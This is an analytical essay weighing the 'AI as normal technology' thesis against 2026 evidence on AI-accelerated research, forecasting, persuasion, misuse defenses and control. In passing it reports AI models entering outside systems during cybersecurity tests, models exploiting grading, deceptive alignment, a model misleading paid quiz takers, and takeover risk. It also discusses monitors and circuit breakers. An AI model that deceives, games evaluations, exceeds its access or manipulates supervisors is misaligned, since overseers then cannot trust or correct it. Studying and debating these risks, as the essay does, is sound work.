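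Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such company data with benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that the same models complete 80% of the time. The benchmark-based estimate was 33 times OpenAI's own figure, which he put at about 12 minutes, and 41 times Google's. Critics have replied that some of the tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. Even so, a gap that large is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's point about construct validity. The gap doesn't show that progress is slow, since OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks doubled in seven months.

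The same figures also support Alexander's point about AI companies. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. AI has spread very fast in this one industry. But people still choose the research priorities and judge the results, and OpenAI said in September that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of research activity because research has many possible bottlenecks.

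The most direct evidence on AI speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, where a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other companies. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

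If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have multiplied researchers' output by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, supposes that better methods and more computing power for training each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, the rate of improvement in methods grows with the square root of labor, so tripling it requires nine times as much labor.

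Cotra's range is four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because the easiest improvements are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, warns that simply extrapolating this feedback would imply superintelligence within a year. The calculation depends heavily on the assumed weights. The extrapolation also assumes that gains on well-defined tasks carry over to choosing what to research, where models were weak in METR's other tests.

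Still, the finding counts against a text both sides had signed, which said that automating part of AI research would only move the bottleneck elsewhere, so that progress would speed up "but not dramatically so". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress at a doubling of the pace due to AI. On November 10 the company said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had already judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

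The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts on the same day. In the joint statement a year earlier, three *AI 2027* authors had given 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI, later than their medians when they published the scenario. All the forecasters in the November update now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the new forecast adds little independent support to METR's finding.

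None of these findings measures how fast AI is spreading through the wider economy. A hospital or a court does not change its procedures because Anthropic's research has sped up, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every figure above and still expect decades of adaptation. But they have become more careful about how far that reasoning extends. In the essay, they applied it even to unlimited progress in methods. They repeated this in the September 2025 guide, but conceded in a footnote that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs.

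The Anthropic finding matters to the thesis because of that condition, but the condition is hard to apply. Alexander points out that his group's forecast contains no discontinuity, only growth that becomes very fast. A doubled pace at one company is probably not the break Narayanan has in mind. But if the pace kept doubling, there might be no single moment at which the condition was clearly met.

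### Is "normal" the right word?

One objection is that the word "normal" makes the thesis empty. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reduce their core claim to a causal account in which benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, a long chain of steps separates a new ability from its effects, and many of the limits lie outside the technology. They call this "almost tautological" and say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone doubt it. If the thesis claims only this, almost no laboratory result could count against it, and someone could accept every step in the chain but expect each to take months.

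The objection holds for the causal account but not for the forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor attach to it, which could turn out to be false. They say that transformation will take decades, and in the joint statement they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. These forecasts need evidence about how long each step takes, which the causal account does not provide.

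Another objection is that the future they describe would not be normal in the ordinary sense. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses AI systems that might be humanlike enough to start a public debate about whether they are conscious and deserve legal rights, which electricity never did. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that "normal" refers to how a technology spreads and who controls it, but few readers would guess that from their title.

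Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that powerful technologies have always had unpredictable social effects, and that AI's effects three to five years ahead are "anyone's guess". Their example is the spread of AI companions, which surprised most observers. This answer addresses uncertainty about society better than uncertainty about the systems themselves, whose behavior can surprise even their developers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but they kept "normal" to signal disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception.

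## Does the normal-technology view answer the fear of losing control of AI?

The usual fear is that people could not control a system far more intelligent than they are. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the property to worry about is power, the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but better tools and knowledge let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that modern humans are in that sense already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

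Narayanan and Kapoor split the feared catastrophe into two steps. First, greater capability gives an AI system more power, and then that power leads to a loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their account, AI-risk advocates doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they rely on alignment, which means getting the system to act as people intend even when it is powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather block the first step. They would give each system only the access its task requires, have monitors call in a person when it behaves oddly, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set limit. They expect such supervision to become a large part of human work and think most companies will want it because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes.

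The plan requires people to remain capable of supervising AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say people will, because the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent than those people. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, objects that this is true only by definition, since any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. In chess, teams of a person and a computer could beat the best computer for some years, but by about 2013 the person no longer added anything.

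Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case because it rewards fast calculation. But predicting a protein's structure or proving a theorem doesn't depend on quick reactions, and AI now does both better than most experts expected. This is a serious problem for their claim that human limits rarely matter. It is less of a problem for the plan to restrict AI's power, since proving a theorem doesn't give a system access to a bank or a power grid.

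### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to the limit in two skills, forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and persuading others to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at either, especially people who work in teams with simple software. Both skills matter for control, since a system that could persuade its supervisors to do anything, for example, would not need to break through their safeguards.

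The forecasting prediction has become much harder to defend since 2025. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, on a scale where zero is a tie. The lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and then to 0.26 in the summer, which could easily be due to chance, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026). Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot.

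Other tests compare AI with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presents a system that matched them on the ForecastBench benchmark. The system did worse than the market consensus on harder questions from prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the consensus was more accurate than the consensus alone. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) noted that by August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament that was still running. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing agents.

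Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the July result. The firm sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. ForecastBench compares today's AI with predictions that superforecasters made in 2024, mostly working alone, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams. Some systems may also be copying the market, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the testers supplied. The Metaculus comparison doesn't rely on old human predictions, and it also ended in a near tie.

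The prediction has barely held up so far. Scott Alexander, who called it "a great test case" in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, expects a decisive answer within two years. If people are already near the limit of forecasting, AI should level off around where it is now. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on the same blog, he puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond people.

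Even then, the two sides might disagree about what "meaningfully" means. Alexander made three rough guesses at the best forecasting score an AI could reach, all better than the best human teams' scores. He then imagined an event that later happens, but that skilled people in a prediction market had priced at 50%. AIs at those three levels would on average have given it a 54%, 56% or 62% chance. An investor would pay a lot for an extra four percentage points, but that improvement would hardly let an AI outwit everyone trying to supervise it.

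Daniel Reeves thinks forecasting is a bad test of how far AI can surpass people. He and his colleagues had earlier found that prediction markets barely beat simple statistical models at predicting film revenues and the results of football and baseball games. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he argues that most events people want to predict are as chaotic as next month's weather. AI may therefore never get far ahead at forecasting, he says, but could still become vastly superhuman at most other things. If he is right, Narayanan and Kapoor could win this bet without showing much about what AI can do in hacking or scientific research.

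Reeves tentatively accepts persuasion as a more meaningful test, but there is less evidence on it. Narayanan and Kapoor object that experiments usually ask people to change an opinion with nothing at stake, or to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 debate experiment with the same weakness, in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people when it had personal information about its opponent.

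Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing the prediction in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). They paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to steer them toward right or wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at misleading them than human persuaders who were paid to succeed, and the people it misled earned less. This counts against the prediction, but not decisively, because the human persuaders had no special training, the sums were small, and a person who believes a false answer has not knowingly acted against their own interests.

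### Why they look for defenses outside the model

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this can never be the main defense against misuse because a request often doesn't show what the output will be used for. A criminal trying to trick an employee into giving up a password might ask a model to summarize public social media profiles and, in a separate request, to write a persuasive email. Either request could come from a marketing department, and only the criminal's own software, which combines the steps, contains the evidence of a crime.

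A model that refused to write any persuasive email would be useless to honest customers, and letting it read their private files to judge their intentions would create a new security risk. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rely on defenses at the point of attack, such as email filters, browsers that block fake websites, and staff training. These defenses were developed against human criminals and work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the email. The equivalent for biological weapons is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and control access to dangerous materials. However, a missed pathogen could do much more harm than a missed email, so the analogy is weakest for the most dangerous attacks.

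Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenses against misuse to help against misalignment too, because hardened infrastructure would resist an AI system acting on its own as well as one working for a criminal. They also consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most "speculative" of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and more measurements settled the question. In contrast, a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade depends on events that have not happened yet, so more observation would not remove much of the uncertainty.

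*AI is Not Normal Technology* compares the risk of losing control of AI to nuclear war, since the outcome depends on billions of future decisions about how to use AI. This comparison and the one to an asteroid both seem partly right. Research can address whether a given training method produces systems that seek power, but not how many companies will use that method under competitive pressure. The asteroid is also an awkward example for playing down the risk, because astronomers could watch it from a safe distance for years, whereas some failures of an AI system might become visible only once it had enough power to do damage.

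### Should governments use extinction probabilities?

Many AI-risk advocates estimate the probability of a catastrophe and use it to compare policies. In the standard calculation, an outcome with value *U* and a 10% chance counts as 0.1 × *U*. A government adds up these figures for each policy and picks the one with the highest total.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject basing policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe because they think nobody has a sound basis for such estimates. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules and the deck. AI catastrophe has no comparable record and no precise model, and people's estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. The effects of policies are also uncertain, and sometimes it is unclear whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. They also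 argue that a liberal state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

The obvious reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government has to decide even without a reliable probability, and that doing nothing also assumes something about the risk. Suppose a policy costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of a disaster that costs 1,000. It is worth adopting if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%, because half of 0.2% of 1,000 is 1. A minister who rejects it for lack of a reliable probability has in effect treated the risk as below 0.2%. But if one expert puts the chance at 0.01% and another at 10%, the calculation can't settle whether to adopt the policy, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's point.

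Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI is correct. This works well for early warning systems and whistleblower protections, but not for every policy they favor. They admit that encouraging open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Recommending that policy therefore involves a judgment about how likely superintelligence is, even without a numerical estimate.

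In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, a former postdoctoral researcher at the Princeton center, and four colleagues describe AI safety as a community with roots in effective altruism and the study of existential risk. They say it draws people in through online forums and career advice and produces much of its own evidence through forecasting, research and prize competitions. If they are right, agreement among its members on estimates of the risk is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who reached their views separately. The study does not show that the members are wrong, and skeptics also have colleagues who tend to agree with them.

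### Resilience or nonproliferation

The practical disagreement is over nonproliferation, or limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through licenses or bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They think nonproliferation would fail because the knowledge to build models is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. It would also make many products depend on a few models, so a single flaw could affect all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Windows.

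The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), published in May, he called their essay one of the best and wisest he had read about AI, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, his main objection is that new dangers emerge from AI that even its developers did not foresee, and that this could justify extraordinary safety measures, such as stopping companies from releasing a model.

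Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that their argument about slow diffusion applies to jobs and the economy, and that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Programs that find software flaws at a scale no person can match have been free to download for years, and they have become standard tools for defenders, who know their own systems best. The essay concedes that such transitions can be painful, as when 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines in the early days of the internet.

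Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that nuclear weapons are a poor model for AI policy. Enriched uranium is hard to make, which gives inspectors something to control. AI has no such bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions might therefore delay access to advanced AI by a few months. For a longer delay, governments would have to control which models and even which research people can publish. Kapoor and Narayanan are more open to modest steps, such as testing models before release so that defenders have time to prepare.

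Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a weak point in their own view. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and power companies to act together, and they call governments' record so far "underwhelming". Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. They say governments must either improve or resort to harsher and less effective controls later. For now, though, the choice is often between an imperfect restriction and a defense that nobody has built. Thompson's point about unforeseen dangers also partly holds, because it is hard to prepare a hospital for an attack that no one has thought of.

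### Do companies stop unsafe systems in time?

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence comes from how organizations adopt technology. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. They argue that if it ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Self-driving cars give this some support. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its license and fell behind the more careful Waymo. Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample, because its harms are hard to trace to a product and neither the market nor regulators did much to stop them.

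In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testing revealed the problem, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but outsiders were exposed to it before anyone had decided to trust the models with access to their systems.

In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. METR thought so mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If a system is safe because its abilities are limited, its good record is weak evidence that a more capable successor will be safe.

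A system might also behave well until it has enough power to do otherwise, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for deception. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is far less confident. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading. That would undermine the gradual trust Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because a system good at passing tests would get more access whether or not it was trustworthy.

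The three-year figure is a judgment that the evidence above does not establish, but that evidence does not support treating the problem as routine either. Defenses outside the model still protect a bank if its supplier's tests are worthless, but they offer less protection inside the AI companies, where models work on the next generation of models. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of its AI development to AI. The AI Futures Project thinks full recursive self-improvement would make Narayanan and Kapoor's limits on AI irrelevant, though Anthropic says it has not yet reached that stage.

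### STABL

Narayanan and Kapoor now treat recursive self-improvement as something to measure. On November 10, 2026, they and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani announced STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Kapoor and colleagues set out four theses behind it:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
- The speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in AI's abilities will.
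- Existing institutions provide stability in a turbulent period but need serious reform.
- Society needs many defenses against AI's risks. Alignment is only one of them, and resilience, the most neglected, should become central.

The last thesis includes alignment in the defense without relying on it, a position close to the 2025 essay's. The treatment of recursive self-improvement has changed more. The essay covered it briefly and described a gradual increase in automation as more likely than a sudden break. STABL puts recursive self-improvement first on its research agenda, as a source of early warnings.

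STABL plans to keep repeating the CRUX tests of open-ended research with better models and software to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. A series of accepted papers would be strong evidence that agents can do AI researchers' work. But Narayanan and Kapoor's case for human control depends on how much freedom companies would then give the agents, which the tests don't measure.
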